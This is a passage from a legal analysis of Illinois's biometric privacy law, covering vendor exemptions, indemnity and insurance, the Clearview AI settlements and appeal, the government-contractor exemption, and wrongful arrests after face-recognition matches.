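BIPA does not apply "in any manner" to a financial institution subject to Title V of the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a 1999 federal law that governs how such institutions handle customers' data. BIPA also exempts these institutions' affiliates, and vendors that serve financial companies have tried to claim the same exemption.

HireVue argued that a suit against a vendor is in effect a suit against its exempt customer, citing its own contracts with health insurers. Judge Daniel declined to decide the point so early in the case, relying on *Davis v. Jumio* (2023), a suit against a company that checks faces against identity documents. The judge in that case had held that the complaint alone could not establish whether a cryptocurrency exchange was a financial institution.

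When Amazon made a similar argument in 2023, the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, rejected it. He held that the exemption covers financial institutions but not their service providers, according to Biometric Update's *Pindrop exempted from biometric data privacy lawsuit*. The Act's wording supports this reading, because it explicitly exempts contractors of state and local agencies but does not mention contractors in its exemption for financial institutions.

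The other argument is that the vendor is a financial institution itself, and it succeeded in the same case. The plaintiffs had telephoned John Hancock, a financial services company, about their retirement accounts. John Hancock routed the calls through Amazon Connect, a cloud service, and a company called Pindrop checked callers' identities from their voiceprints. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, decided their appeal in May 2026. Porter (2026), in *McGoveran v. Amazon Web Services, Inc*, wrote for a unanimous panel that Pindrop was exempt, reasoning as follows:

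1. BIPA takes its definition of a financial institution from the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which covers any institution whose business is engaging in financial activities.
2. Those activities include any that the Federal Reserve Board has found to be closely related to banking.
3. The Board's list includes "authenticating the identity of persons conducting financial and nonfinancial transactions".
4. The plaintiffs conceded that Pindrop authenticated John Hancock's customers during financial transactions.

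Amazon won on different grounds. The court held that BIPA did not apply because Amazon's conduct had not occurred primarily and substantially in Illinois. Amazon received the calls on servers in Virginia, Pindrop was in Georgia, and John Hancock was in Massachusetts. The callers were in Illinois, but the court gave more weight to where Amazon acted.

*McGoveran* could exempt much of the identity-checking industry. The Board's phrase includes nonfinancial transactions, so a vendor that matches faces to documents for a dating app might also claim the exemption. The ruling does not cover such a vendor, because Pindrop's work for John Hancock was financial. A judge in Illinois could still disagree with the ruling, because it does not bind courts there and the court gave little attention to the separate requirement that the institution be subject to Title V. The law firm Dorsey nevertheless sees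 the decision as a sign of another shift in favour of defendants.

The reasoning about servers may help more vendors than the exemption does. A vendor can keep its computers in Virginia, but an employer in Chicago cannot move its workers there, so customers will bear more of the cost if other courts follow *McGoveran*.

### Indemnity clauses and insurance

The company that pays the plaintiffs may recover the money from someone else through an indemnity clause, in which one party to a contract promises to cover certain losses of the other. A time-clock contract might require the employer to indemnify the vendor if workers sue over missing releases. The workers can still sue the vendor because the clause does not bind them, so it protects the vendor only as far as the employer can pay.

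A contract clause that shifts liability to the employer makes sense if the employer can collect releases more cheaply than the vendor. It weakens deterrence if the problem lies in the product's design, which only the vendor can change. A vendor that promises to indemnify its customers bears the risk for all of them, so it has good reason to build in a consent screen, but the customers have less reason to check that anyone uses it. Price offsets some of these effects, because an employer that understands the risk will pay less for a time clock if it has to bear it. A small business that has never heard of BIPA, however, will not ask for a discount.

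Insurance can shift the cost again, from the customer to its insurer. In *West Bend Mutual v. Krishna Schaumburg Tan* (2021), the Illinois Supreme Court required an insurer to defend a tanning salon accused of giving a customer's fingerprint to an outside vendor. The salon's business policy covered publication of material that violated someone's privacy, and the court held that sharing the fingerprint with one company counted as publication. Insurers probably hadn't priced BIPA claims into such policies, so the salon was covered for a risk it had hardly paid to insure. This weakens deterrence more than a policy whose premium depends on whether the business gets written releases.

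Many insurers have since added exclusions for biometric claims. The insured company must then pay these claims itself, which strengthens deterrence if it has the money. If it does not, the exclusion may only leave less money for the plaintiffs or shift the loss to another defendant.

In an invented example, an employer and a time-clock vendor settle a class action for $10 million, with the vendor contributing $6 million and the employer $4 million. Their contract requires the employer to indemnify the vendor for up to $3 million, and the employer has an old insurance policy that pays $5 million. The vendor has no insurance for biometric claims.

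| Situation | Vendor pays | Employer pays | Employer's insurer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement shares only | $6 million | $4 million | $0 |
| With the indemnity | $3 million | $7 million | $0 |
| With the indemnity and insurance | $3 million | $2 million | $5 million |
| With the indemnity, a biometric exclusion, and an employer that can pay only $5 million | $5 million | $5 million | $0 |

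Suppose the vendor can avoid any suit by adding a $1 million consent screen before it sells the clock, and it puts the chance of a suit at 25 percent. Without the indemnity, its expected share of the settlement is $1.5 million, so the screen is worth adding. With an indemnity from an employer that can pay, the expected share falls to $750,000, and the screen is no longer worth adding. In the last row, the expected share rises to $1.25 million, which makes the screen worth adding again. An exclusion in the customer's policy can thus deter the vendor if the vendor knows how little its customer could pay.

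## The lawsuits against Clearview AI

Clearview AI's legal history is the closest thing to a full test of whether private lawsuits can take a surveillance product off the market, because its product could hardly comply with BIPA, it had too little money to pay statutory damages, and it could still sell to government customers. So far the lawsuits have closed most of its private market, but the company still runs its face database and sells searches of it to government agencies.

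### The face database and its exposure

Hoan Ton-That and Richard Schwartz founded Clearview in 2017. Its software copies photographs from public web pages, a practice called scraping, and makes a template of each face, which the court papers call a facial vector. A customer uploads a picture of a stranger, and the service returns photographs of that person from its database, with links to the pages they came from. As Hamilton wrote for the Seventh Circuit, a search can reveal someone's name and, depending on the pages, their relationships, politics and religion.

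The public first heard of Clearview on January 18, 2020, when The New York Times published an exposé. Its database then held about three billion images. Wainer, in *Take It at Face Value*, puts its customers at about 2,200, including police forces, companies and individuals. The ACLU describes some of the individuals as wealthy. The plaintiffs in the later class action alleged that Clearview had also given access to political allies, including members of Congress.

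A plaintiff filed the first federal class action in Chicago four days after the newspaper article. Clearview had been collecting faces for more than two years with almost no risk of a suit, because the people in its database did not know about it. The article raised p, the chance of a suit, from nearly zero to near certainty. Eleven class actions from four federal districts eventually came before Judge Coleman in Chicago.

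Clearview cancelled its private customers' accounts after the suits began, though bad publicity, which started the same week, may have contributed. In April 2021 the plaintiffs asked Judge Coleman for a preliminary injunction, and in June the company agreed to stop passing Illinois residents' biometric data to anyone. But Clearview kept collecting images, and by October 2021 its database had grown to about ten billion, according to Coleman.

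### The ACLU settlement

The ACLU, its Illinois branch and four other groups sued Clearview in an Illinois state court in May 2020. The groups' members and clients included survivors of domestic violence, sex workers and immigrants, who have particular reasons to fear a tool that can identify a stranger. The plaintiffs sought an injunction instead of damages, so it mattered less that Clearview had little money.

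Judge Pamela McLean Meyerson refused to dismiss the case in August 2021. Clearview then filed a counterclaim based on BIPA's exemption for government contractors. The two sides signed the ACLU's *Settlement Agreement & Release* on May 4, 2022. A week later, Meyerson put its main terms into effect through the Circuit Court of Cook County's *Consent Order of Permanent and Time-Limited Injunctions Against Defendant Clearview AI, Inc* (2022). Clearview admitted no wrongdoing, and Meyerson did not rule on the merits.

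The first clause permanently bars Clearview from giving private companies or individuals paid or free access to its database anywhere in the United States. It also covers government employees acting outside their official capacity. Clearview may still serve a private customer if it meets BIPA's duties, which it can hardly do, or if one of BIPA's exemptions applies. The exemptions might allow sales to some banks. The ban also ends if the law changes to allow private access, for example through a new federal statute.

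The ACLU probably could not have won a nationwide ban at trial, because BIPA does not apply outside Illinois. But Clearview had already given up its private customers, so the settlement's broad ban was a smaller concession than it seems. The ban mainly prevented the company from going back to those customers once the publicity faded.

Until May 11, 2027, five years after the court entered the order, Clearview may not give access to state or local agencies in Illinois, including the police, or to contractors working for those agencies there. Until then, it also may not serve any private company in Illinois, even one that BIPA exempts.

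**No other limitations.** The third clause confirms that Clearview may work with federal agencies, including those in Illinois, and with agencies of other states and their contractors. The table shows who can get access under the settlement if the law does not change.

| Customer | Until May 11, 2027 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Private company outside Illinois | Only under BIPA's rules or exemptions | Same |
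| Private company in Illinois | No | Only under BIPA's rules or exemptions |
| Illinois state or local agency | No | Yes |
| Agency of another state | Yes | Yes |
| Federal agency, including its Illinois offices | Yes | Yes |

**Releases.** In the fourth and fifth clauses, the plaintiffs give up their existing claims and their right to sue over the same business practices in the future, as long as Clearview complies. If Illinois restricts sales to its own agencies after the five-year ban ends, the plaintiffs can ask the court to let them sue over those sales. The releases do not bind anyone else, which is why the class action could continue. Only the parties can enforce the settlement, so if Clearview secretly sold access to a shop, a customer whose face the shop searched could not enforce the ban.

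Clearview agreed to delete every face template it had made before it stopped serving private customers. But it could make new templates from the same photographs as long as it operated under a BIPA exemption, which it said it already did. The plaintiffs acknowledged that Clearview "will re-create or already has recreated" the templates. Clearview also had to delay the deletion because it had a duty to preserve evidence for other lawsuits. Until that duty ended, it could use the old templates only for the litigation. Some of those lawsuits are still open, so the old templates may well still exist.

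This clause achieved very little because Clearview could replace what it deleted by running its software over the photographs again. The company seems to regard permanent deletion as a much greater threat. In its dispute with Britain's data protection regulator, it argued that a deletion order could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

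To opt out of Clearview's search results, Illinois residents must upload a photograph of their face through an online form. Clearview must then try to keep them out of its results and avoid collecting more pictures of them. It may use the uploaded photograph only for this purpose and to meet its obligations in litigation. Clearview also agreed to spend $50,000 to advertise the form. The opt-out requires residents to act, whereas BIPA ordinarily puts that burden on the company.

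For the same five years, Clearview must filter out photographs whose location data places them in Illinois. A picture of a Chicago resident can pass through the filter if it has no location data.

Clearview agreed to pay the plaintiffs' lawyers $250,000 in four instalments over a year. With advertising, the settlement cost it $300,000 in cash, about 0.13 percent of the company's value two years later. In the formula for expected liability, nearly all the cost of this suit was in B, the business lost to an injunction. The settlement kept B low by letting Clearview keep its government customers.

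### The free-speech defence

Clearview also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers its business. On this view, Clearview looks at photographs anyone can see, sorts them and tells the police what it finds, so a law that requires consent restricts speech. If courts accepted this argument, BIPA could not be enforced for public photographs, however high the damages were.

The ACLU replied that making a face template is conduct rather than speech. It compared this to extracting a DNA profile from a used water bottle, arguing that people who leave their DNA in public do not thereby publish the profile. In 2022 Coleman found that the creation of the database "involves both speech and nonspeech elements". American courts generally allow more regulation of such mixed conduct than of speech itself, and Coleman let the BIPA claims proceed.

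California courts have examined the defence more closely in *Renderos v. Clearview AI*, filed in 2021. The case page *Renderos et al v Clearview et al (Facial Recognition Surveillance)* lists four individuals and two organisations, Mijente Support Committee and NorCal Resist Fund, as plaintiffs. They say their activities expose them to retaliation by police and immigration authorities. California has no equivalent of BIPA, so they rely on the right to control commercial use of one's likeness, the privacy right in the state constitution, and a law against unlawful business practices.

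Clearview asked for dismissal under California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets judges quickly end weak lawsuits that target people for speaking on public issues. In the Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re: Ruling on Submitted Matter* (2022), Judge Evelio Grillo refused. He divided the business into four steps:

1. Scraping photographs from the internet, which he considered lawful.
2. Analysing the faces in them.
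3. Keeping the resulting database.
4. Selling the information to the police, which he considered as lawful as selling them cars or uniforms.

Grillo held that the suit concerned Clearview's analysis and database, neither of which was speech. If they were unlawful, he reasoned, the lawful steps before and after would not make them lawful. He contrasted Clearview with a bystander who shows an officer a photograph of a fleeing suspect. Biometric Update's *Biometric data privacy complaint against Clearview proceeds after motions rejected* reports that Floyd Abrams, a lawyer for Clearview, welcomed the finding on scraping but said that other parts of the ruling conflicted with the First Amendment.

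A California appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2025. The plaintiffs did not seem to dispute that sending search results to the police could count as speech. But the judges found no authority for applying the anti-SLAPP law to an unprotected activity just because it leads to a protected one, according to MLex's *Clearview AI loses California anti-SLAPP appeal seeking to block privacy suit* (2025). They also doubted that the results contributed to public debate. Biometric Update's *Clearview AI data harvesting not protected speech, says California appeals court* quotes them as saying that Clearview sells the results for profit, delivers them in confidence, and forbids customers to disclose them, even later in court.

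These decisions only allowed the cases to continue. The appeals court was applying a state law on early dismissal, and Bloomberg Law notes that it did not publish its opinion, which greatly limits the opinion's value as precedent. The line between analysis and speech is also less secure than Grillo suggested. A journalist has to analyse public records before writing about them, so a ban on the analysis would stop the article. Newspapers also take people's likenesses and use them in a profit-making business every day, although Grillo wrote that nobody has a First Amendment right to do so.

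The better argument is the narrower one that BIPA restricts only the making and use of a face template, and leaves Clearview free to copy a photograph, publish it and comment on it. A computer can use the template to recognise someone, but a person would learn nothing from reading it.

### A share of the company

The plaintiffs in the federal class action wanted money. If Clearview had templates of ten million Illinois residents, BIPA damages of $1,000 each would come to $10 billion, about 44 times the company's later value. Coleman wrote that Clearview's investment and government contracts had dried up during the litigation. In 2022 the two sides asked Wayne Andersen, a retired federal judge, to mediate, but the talks failed because the plaintiffs insisted on a large payment that Clearview said it could not afford.

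Andersen examined Clearview's finances and doubted that it had enough money even to get through a trial. Some of its lenders also had a security interest in its technology, so they would be paid before the class if the company went bankrupt. When talks resumed in 2023, both sides accepted that the class would have to take a share of the company.

The two sides agreed on a payment equal to the value of 23 percent of Clearview. A January 2024 estimate valued the company at about $225 million, which made the class's stake worth $51.75 million. The class would receive nothing immediately, but would be paid if Clearview went public, merged or was sold. A court-appointed settlement master could instead sell the stake to an investor, or demand 17 percent of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's final approval. The master had until September 30, 2027 to demand the revenue, about two and a half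 years after Coleman approved the deal in March 2025. For 17 percent of revenue to equal $51.75 million, Clearview would have needed about $304 million in revenue over that period.

The lawyers were to receive 39.1 percent of the fund, or about $20.2 million at the fund's estimated value. That left $31.5 million for class members who filed claims. Each claimant from Illinois would get ten shares of this money, each claimant from California, New York or Virginia would get five, and everyone else would get one. The settlement administrator expected between 65,000 and 125,000 valid claims, from a class that included almost everyone in the country whose face had appeared online.

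The next table shows how the money would be divided among 100,000 claimants. The numbers of claimants from each place are invented.

| Claimant's state | Claimants | Shares each | Payment each | Payment if all shares were equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 20,000 | 10 | $788 | $315 |
| California, New York or Virginia | 30,000 | 5 | $394 | $315 |
| Elsewhere | 50,000 | 1 | $79 | $315 |

The settlement placed no new limits on Clearview's business. It also released Macy's without requiring the retailer to pay anything.

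None of the eight original class representatives agreed to the settlement. The lead lawyers said the representatives' own attorneys had other plans, such as settling for an injunction alone, suing Clearview's customers, or continuing the case until the company went bankrupt. The lead lawyers replaced the eight with four new representatives who supported the settlement.

### The appeal

Robert Weissman and Rick Claypool, two class members from outside the four favoured states, appealed with the help of Public Citizen, a consumer group. Public Citizen's *In re Clearview AI Consumer Privacy Litigation* argues that the deal required class members to endorse the conduct they were suing over. Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric data privacy lawsuits* reports that 24 states and the District of Columbia support the appeal.

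On July 13, 2026, the Seventh Circuit vacated Coleman's approval, meaning that it cancelled it, but rejected most of the objections:

- **The settlement contained no injunction.** Hamilton answered that only the Illinois members had BIPA claims, which could not justify a nationwide order, and that the ACLU settlement already restricted private sales. The nationwide members had a claim for unjust enrichment, meaning that Clearview had profited unfairly at their expense. Courts usually remedy that with money, and the law on it varies between states. Clearview was also unlikely to settle if it had to give up its business.
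- **The class might receive nothing.** The court accepted this risk, because the alternative was a substantial risk of bankruptcy. It noted that the stake could also gain value.
- **The payment depended on the growth of the business that had injured the class.** Hamilton thought that the weight of this objection depended on the strength of the legal claims, and the objectors had not identified a statute that Clearview's current practices clearly violated. Whether to allow the business at all was a question for legislators.

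The court did accept an objection about who had negotiated the division of the money. All four new representatives came from states whose residents would receive five or ten shares, and nobody represented only the people who would receive one. The fund was fixed at 23 percent of the company, so a larger share for one group left less for the others. In the invented example above, a claimant from Ohio receives $236 less under the ten-to-one ratio than with equal shares, and a claimant from Illinois receives $473 more, so a representative from Illinois could hardly bargain on behalf of the claimant from Ohio.

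Hamilton thought Illinois members probably deserved more, since BIPA gave them the strongest claims, and he did not find that the ratio was wrong. But he said a court could not judge how much more they deserved unless somebody had argued for the people who belong only to the nationwide class. A new settlement would need a separate representative, with a separate lawyer, for those people. Hamilton also called the replacement of all eight original representatives a potential "red flag" and asked the trial court to look into it. If the parties propose a similar deal, that court must examine Clearview's revenue directly, because Coleman had approved the 17 percent option without estimating its value.

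### Growth or bankruptcy

Wainer and other critics object that the settlement would compensate victims with money from the practice that injured them. If Clearview adds another ten billion faces and wins more police contracts, the class's stake in the company becomes more valuable. The class's lawyers, who are paid only when the class is, would also benefit from the company's success.

One class member, identified as Lee, told Coleman, "Simply put, I don't care if Clearview goes bankrupt." Lee wanted the conduct to stop and had no interest in a small part of the profits. But bankruptcy might not have stopped it, because the lenders with a claim on Clearview's technology could have sold it to another company. Pay By Touch's bankruptcy had raised the same danger. For people who want the database gone, an enforceable order against re-creating it would be more useful than either bankruptcy or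 shares.

The settlement was probably reasonable as compensation, given how little Clearview could pay, but it is harder to defend as a deterrent. It was far harsher relative to the company's wealth than other BIPA settlements. Coleman noted that Facebook had paid less than 1 percent of its market value. But Clearview's other shareholders would still have kept 77 percent of a company worth $225 million, or about $173 million. A founder planning a similar product could reasonably conclude that it was worth building even if a lawsuit was certain.

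Once the stake is fixed, it also does little to change how the company behaves. The shareholders keep 77 cents of every additional dollar of value, so almost any expansion that was attractive before the settlement remains so. The stake works more like a tax on Clearview's success than like damages for each new face, which would discourage the company from adding faces.

These figures exclude Clearview's legal fees and the private business it lost, and the company might have been worth much more without the lawsuits. Its founders may therefore have lost more than 23 percent. Still, much of that loss came from closing the private market, which suggests that restrictions on whom it could sell to hurt Clearview more than the prospect of damages it could not pay.

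### Government sales and the California trial

Clearview's remaining market is public agencies and their contractors. In 2024 Ton-That told *Inc.* magazine that the company could reach $1 billion to $2 billion in annual recurring revenue within five or ten years. That was a founder's sales pitch, but Clearview does have federal customers. Immigration and Customs Enforcement has spent money on Clearview, according to *clearview*, Techdirt's collection of posts about the company. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Indian Affairs was using the service months before it announced plans to buy six accounts for missing-person investigations without competitive bidding.

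Clearview's product is also becoming more capable. *Clearview AI prototype points to next phase of facial recognition* (Kimery, 2026) describes an AI tool that could automatically research a person's background and associates after matching their face. The ACLU settlement does not prevent Clearview from selling such a tool to the federal government.

The states that objected to the class settlement before Coleman said explicitly that they were not asking for a ban on law enforcement access. On appeal they proposed that Clearview at least let anyone in the country opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025). By March 2025 Clearview already offered opt-outs under newer state laws in twelve states, including California and Virginia but not New York.

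The class action is now back in the trial court, where the parties may negotiate a different settlement or keep litigating. *Clay*, the Seventh Circuit's ruling on repeated scans, may weaken the Illinois members' position, since Clearview often has several photographs of the same person. But the ruling hardly changes how much they could collect, because Clearview could not come close to paying even one $1,000 award for each Illinois resident in its database.

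The plaintiffs in *Renderos* object to Clearview collecting, analyzing and storing their faces, whoever its customers are, so selling only to the police does not answer their claims. Grillo also asked whether a company may build a database for the police that the police might not lawfully be able to build themselves, but he left that question to the legislature. If the plaintiffs win, the court could order changes to the database, although Clearview could argue that the First Amendment requires a narrower order.

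Grillo declined to decide in advance what an injunction might cover. The court set a jury trial for March 1, 2027, ten weeks before the ban on sales to Illinois agencies ends. The case would be the first against Clearview to reach a jury.

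## Sales to government agencies and the contractor exemption

BIPA has two gaps that matter to a vendor with government customers. First, the Act's duties apply only to a "private entity", a term that excludes state and local agencies and the Illinois courts. Someone whose face the Chicago police scan without consent therefore has no BIPA claim against the city. Second, section 25(e), the government contractor exemption, excludes contractors, subcontractors and agents "when working for" a "State agency or local unit of government".

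Without the exemption, a police department could run its own face search but would struggle to buy the service from a vendor, because the vendor would be liable for every face in the database. Section 25(e) covers much more than police tools, though, and the main cases about it involve employers that scanned fingerprints and also did some work for the government.

### Navy Pier and the early rulings

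Martina Enriquez clocked in and out with her fingerprint at Navy Pier, a tourist attraction in Chicago. In 2011, the public authority that owns the pier handed its operation to a non-profit company, Navy Pier, Inc., under a lease at $1 a year. Enriquez sued the company in 2020 for taking her fingerprint without informed consent. She argued that the company was a tenant, not a contractor, because it paid the authority and received no wages from it.

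The Appellate Court of Illinois disagreed in *Enriquez v. Navy Pier, Inc* (2022). State law required the authority to provide for the pier's development, and Navy Pier, Inc. did that work under a contract, whatever the contract was called. The court found that the company met all three conditions for the exemption: the defendant must be a contractor, its customer must be a unit of government, and it must have been working for that unit when it collected or shared the data.

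The court added that the scans were within the scope of the company's work for the authority, because the contract gave the company its power to hire staff. Enriquez had not disputed this, and the company existed only to run the pier, so the court did not need to decide how the exemption applies to a contractor that also has private business. The order was also unpublished, so it is not binding precedent. According to Crowell & Moring's *Government Contractors, Take Note* (2026), contractors later argued that the exemption barred BIPA suits against them in all circumstances.

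Trial judges were divided. One Illinois judge held in 2023 that "when" refers only to time, so a company with a current government contract was exempt even for unrelated scans. Two others leaned toward exempting only scans related to the contract, as did Jorge Alonso, a federal judge in Chicago, in *Payton v. Union Pacific Railroad Company* (2025). Union Pacific scanned truck drivers' fingerprints at its freight yards from 2013 to 2021. During those years it also ran commuter trains for Metra, a public rail agency, and improved a railway crossing for the state in Steeleville, more than 300 miles from the Chicago yards.

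Alonso thought it absurd for the Steeleville crossing to exempt the fingerprint gates. He required a connection, or "nexus", between the violation and the government work. Union Pacific pointed out that Metra's trains ran on the same lines as its freight, but Alonso held that shared tracks were not enough. In October 2025 he stood by his ruling but let the railway ask the Seventh Circuit to review it, because he accepted that the question was open to debate (Beecher Local, *Union Pacific to ask appeals court for biometrics lawsuit exemption*, 2025).

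### Thomas v. Cornerstone Services

Cornerstone Services supports people with intellectual and developmental disabilities. Tiara Thomas worked there from 2020 to 2022, when a state agency paid Cornerstone more than $23 million a year, or 60 to 73 percent of its revenue. Employees clocked in with a finger and had signed a consent form. Thomas sued over the disclosure of fingerprint data to ADP, Cornerstone's payroll processor, alleging that the form did not tell employees their data would be sent there.

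The trial judge refused to dismiss the case and certified two questions, meaning that he referred them to the appellate court before the case went further:

1. Does the exemption cover only contractors that work exclusively for state agencies or local governments?
2. If not, what does "when working for" the agency mean?

The appellate court at first declined to hear the appeal, but in March 2025 the Illinois Supreme Court directed it to answer the questions. It did so on April 28, 2026, in *Thomas v. Cornerstone Services* (2026). The court answered no to the first question because the legislature could have limited the exemption to exclusive contractors but had not, and the court would not add that limit itself.

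On the second question, the court held that the exemption covers only violations that occurred within the scope of the contractor's government work. Cornerstone had relied on a dictionary definition of "when" as "at what time", which would have exempted everything it did while it held a state contract. Justice Bertani replied that courts must read the whole phrase, and that "working for" an agency means serving it. He reasoned that the phrase would be meaningless if holding a contract were enough. He also wrote that exempting all of a company's activities because of one contract would defeat the purpose of the Act.

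The argument about meaningless words is not conclusive, because on Cornerstone's reading the phrase could still make clear that the exemption ends with the contract. The argument from purpose is stronger. If Cornerstone had won, a vendor that sold a cheap subscription to one village police department could have searched strangers' faces for any shop in Illinois without BIPA liability until the subscription ended.

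Cornerstone warned that contractors would have to divide their workforces into exempt and non-exempt parts. The court observed that contractors could obtain consent instead. That works for an employer like Cornerstone, which already had a form and needed only to mention ADP on it, but not for a company that collects face data from strangers.

*Thomas* is a published opinion, so Illinois trial judges must follow it unless another appellate district disagrees, and federal judges normally give such decisions great weight. No further appeal has been reported. The case went back to the trial court, which must decide whether sending the fingerprints to ADP was part of Cornerstone's work for the state.

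That may be difficult, because an employee might clock in once and then help a state-funded client in the morning and a private client in the afternoon. Crowell & Moring cites payroll processing as an example of general administration, which suggests it falls outside government work, but the court in *Enriquez* found that time-clock scans fell within it. Perkins Coie's *BIPA’s Government Contractor Exemption* (2026) advises companies to assess their biometric practices function by function. Alonso considered whether any reasonable person on either side of the contract would think the contract involved collecting fingerprints. Under that approach, an employer would have a better case if the agency had asked for the scans.

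### One database for police and shops

Suppose a vendor makes face templates from online photographs and sells searches of a single database to Illinois police departments and shops. *Thomas* settles some of the vendor's legal position, but not the most valuable part.

| What the vendor does | Exempt under section 25(e)? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Runs a search under a contract with an Illinois police department | Yes | *Thomas* |
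| Runs a search for a shop | No | *Thomas* |
| Makes templates before it has any government contract | No | *Thomas* |
| Makes templates that both police and shops will search | Unclear | Arguable either way |
| Works for a federal agency | Probably not | Alonso left the question open |
| Works for police in another state | Probably not | Arguable from the wording |

The vendor could argue that making the templates is within the scope of its police work, because the police cannot search a database that does not exist, and that under *Thomas* having private customers does not forfeit the exemption. The plaintiffs could answer that the vendor also made the templates to sell to shops, which is private work. They could compare the database to Union Pacific's tracks, which served public and private customers without making the freight business exempt. The comparison is imperfect because Metra's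 trains could run without the truck drivers' fingerprints. Still, the plaintiffs seem to have the better argument while shops are paying for the same templates, since the shops' searches alone would have required the vendor to obtain releases.

Potential liability depends heavily on how much the exemption covers. If the database holds templates of two million Illinois residents and the exemption covers none of them, damages of $1,000 each come to $2 billion. If only the shop searches fall outside the exemption, and they identified 5,000 people, the total is $5 million.

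A vendor can avoid much of this uncertainty by no longer selling to shops. Biometric Update's *Clearview wants U.S. judge to rethink her decision* describes Clearview making that argument after it had cut off its private customers. People still have five years to sue over earlier violations, but for a new company, section 25(e) is a reason to sell to the police from the start.

### Federal agencies and other states

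Union Pacific had also carried shipments for the US Postal Service and the Defense Department, some through the yards where it scanned drivers. Alonso wrote that a court would first have to decide whether section 25(e) covers federal work, and put off that question until the two sides finished gathering evidence.

The exemption's wording suggests that it does not cover contractors for federal agencies. Section 25(e) mentions state agencies and local units of government, whereas section 15 allows disclosures required by "State or federal law", so the legislature evidently knew how to include the federal government when it wanted to. A vendor to a federal agency may still have other defences. Federal law sometimes protects contractors for work that an agency validly authorised and directed, and the Constitution limits how far a state can regulate the federal government's own operations. A vendor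 that scraped faces on its own initiative, before any agency asked it to, would have more difficulty using the contractor defence.

It is also unclear whether "State agency" includes agencies of other states. In an Illinois statute, the capitalised "State" most naturally means Illinois, but "local unit of government" has no similar sign that it is limited to Illinois. A vendor to the Indianapolis police might instead rely on the rule that the events behind a BIPA claim must occur primarily and substantially in Illinois. Read literally, section 25(e) gives a vendor more protection when it works for the Chicago police than when it works for the FBI or for police in Indiana. The legislators probably did not intend this, since they were writing a law about shops and banks.

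### Constitutional claims against the agency

People whom BIPA does not help may still have a claim against the agency that used the product. Their main option is Section 1983, an 1871 federal civil rights law that lets individuals sue state and local officials who violate their constitutional rights. A winning plaintiff can usually recover legal fees, but the law has no statutory damages, so the plaintiff has to prove a loss to receive a substantial sum.

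The plaintiff must also show a constitutional violation, most often an arrest without probable cause, which the Fourth Amendment forbids. Millions of people may be in a face database, but very few of them will be arrested because of a false match. Those few then face different obstacles depending on whom they sue:

- **Individual officers** have qualified immunity, which protects them from damages unless they violated a right that earlier decisions had clearly established. This is a serious obstacle with a new technology, because there may be few earlier decisions about it.
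- **Cities** do not have qualified immunity, but they are not automatically liable for what their officers do. The plaintiff must show that a city policy or custom caused the violation, which can include a deliberate failure to train officers.
- **State agencies** cannot be sued for damages under Section 1983 at all.
- **Federal agencies and officers** are outside Section 1983, and the US Supreme Court has nearly closed the equivalent claim against federal officers. A wrongly arrested person may have a claim against the federal government under a separate law, the Federal Tort Claims Act.

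Injunctions are also hard to obtain. To get a court to forbid a practice, a person must generally show a real risk of being harmed by it again, and few people can prove that the police are likely to arrest them a second time because of a false match.

### Wrongful arrests after a false match

The best-known case is that of Robert Williams, a Black man whom Detroit police arrested outside his home in January 2020, in front of his wife and two young daughters. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, the police were investigating a 2018 theft of watches from a shop. They sent a blurry image from the shop's camera to the Michigan State Police, whose face search returned Williams's expired driving licence photograph as a possible match. Detroit police then showed his picture in a photo lineup to a security contractor who had not witnessed the theft, only watched the same footage.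 A detective obtained an arrest warrant without telling the judge how unreliable this evidence was. Williams spent thirty hours in a cell.

In 2021 Williams sued the detective, the city and its police chief. He alleged that the detective had misled the judge, and that Detroit had no policy on face recognition and had failed to train its officers. He needed the two allegations about Detroit to make the city itself liable. The State Police had run the search but was not a defendant.

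Detroit settled in June 2024 for $300,000, as White (2024) reported in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*, and also agreed to pay legal fees. The ACLU's *Civil Rights Advocates Achieve the Nation’s Strongest Police Department Policy* sets out the changes that the city accepted:

- Police may not arrest anyone solely because of a face recognition result, or because of a photo lineup that directly follows one.
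- They may not hold a lineup based on a face recognition lead without independent and reliable evidence linking the suspect to the crime.
- Officers receive training on the technology, including its higher error rates for people of color.
- The city audits every case since 2017 in which police used face recognition to obtain an arrest warrant.

A federal court can enforce these terms for four years. The department was also under pressure from another wrongful arrest, that of Porcha Woodruff. MIRS's *Detroit Police Settle Facial Recognition Lawsuit* notes that the department changed its face recognition and lineup policies after that arrest. The settlement may have mattered mainly because it made the new rules enforceable in court. Detroit could still use face recognition, although Nathan Freed Wessler, one of Williams's lawyers at the ACLU, would have preferred lawmakers to ban police from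 using it.

On November 6, 2026, Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss a wrongful-arrest suit in Kentucky against a police detective, Ryan Kilmer, or to grant him qualified immunity at this stage. Police in Florence had arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio in 2024 on suspicion of check fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. Osorio sued Kilmer, who denies wrongdoing and argued that Osorio had not shown a violation of clearly established law. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) quotes Meredith as saying that the Constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

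The ruling makes it harder for other officers to say that they could not have known this, but one trial judge's decision does not clearly establish the law elsewhere. In the complaint, Osorio also alleges that the Florence police already had a policy of treating face recognition only as a source of leads. If so, the city can argue that Kilmer broke its rules, a defence that Detroit did not have. A sensible written policy therefore protects the public and also protects the city from liability, unless the city fails to train its officers to follow it. Training is also the central issue in a suit against the Reno police, according to *Reno PD liability in facial recognition arrest lawsuit comes down to training* (Burt, 2026).

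The sums may rise. Angela Lipps, a grandmother from Tennessee, spent six months in detention over bank thefts in North Dakota that she had not committed. ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026) reported that she is seeking $10 million, and TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) identifies the defendants as the city of Fargo and a detective. Her demand is a poor guide to what a settlement would be, but a larger payment than Williams received would not be surprising because she was held for far longer.

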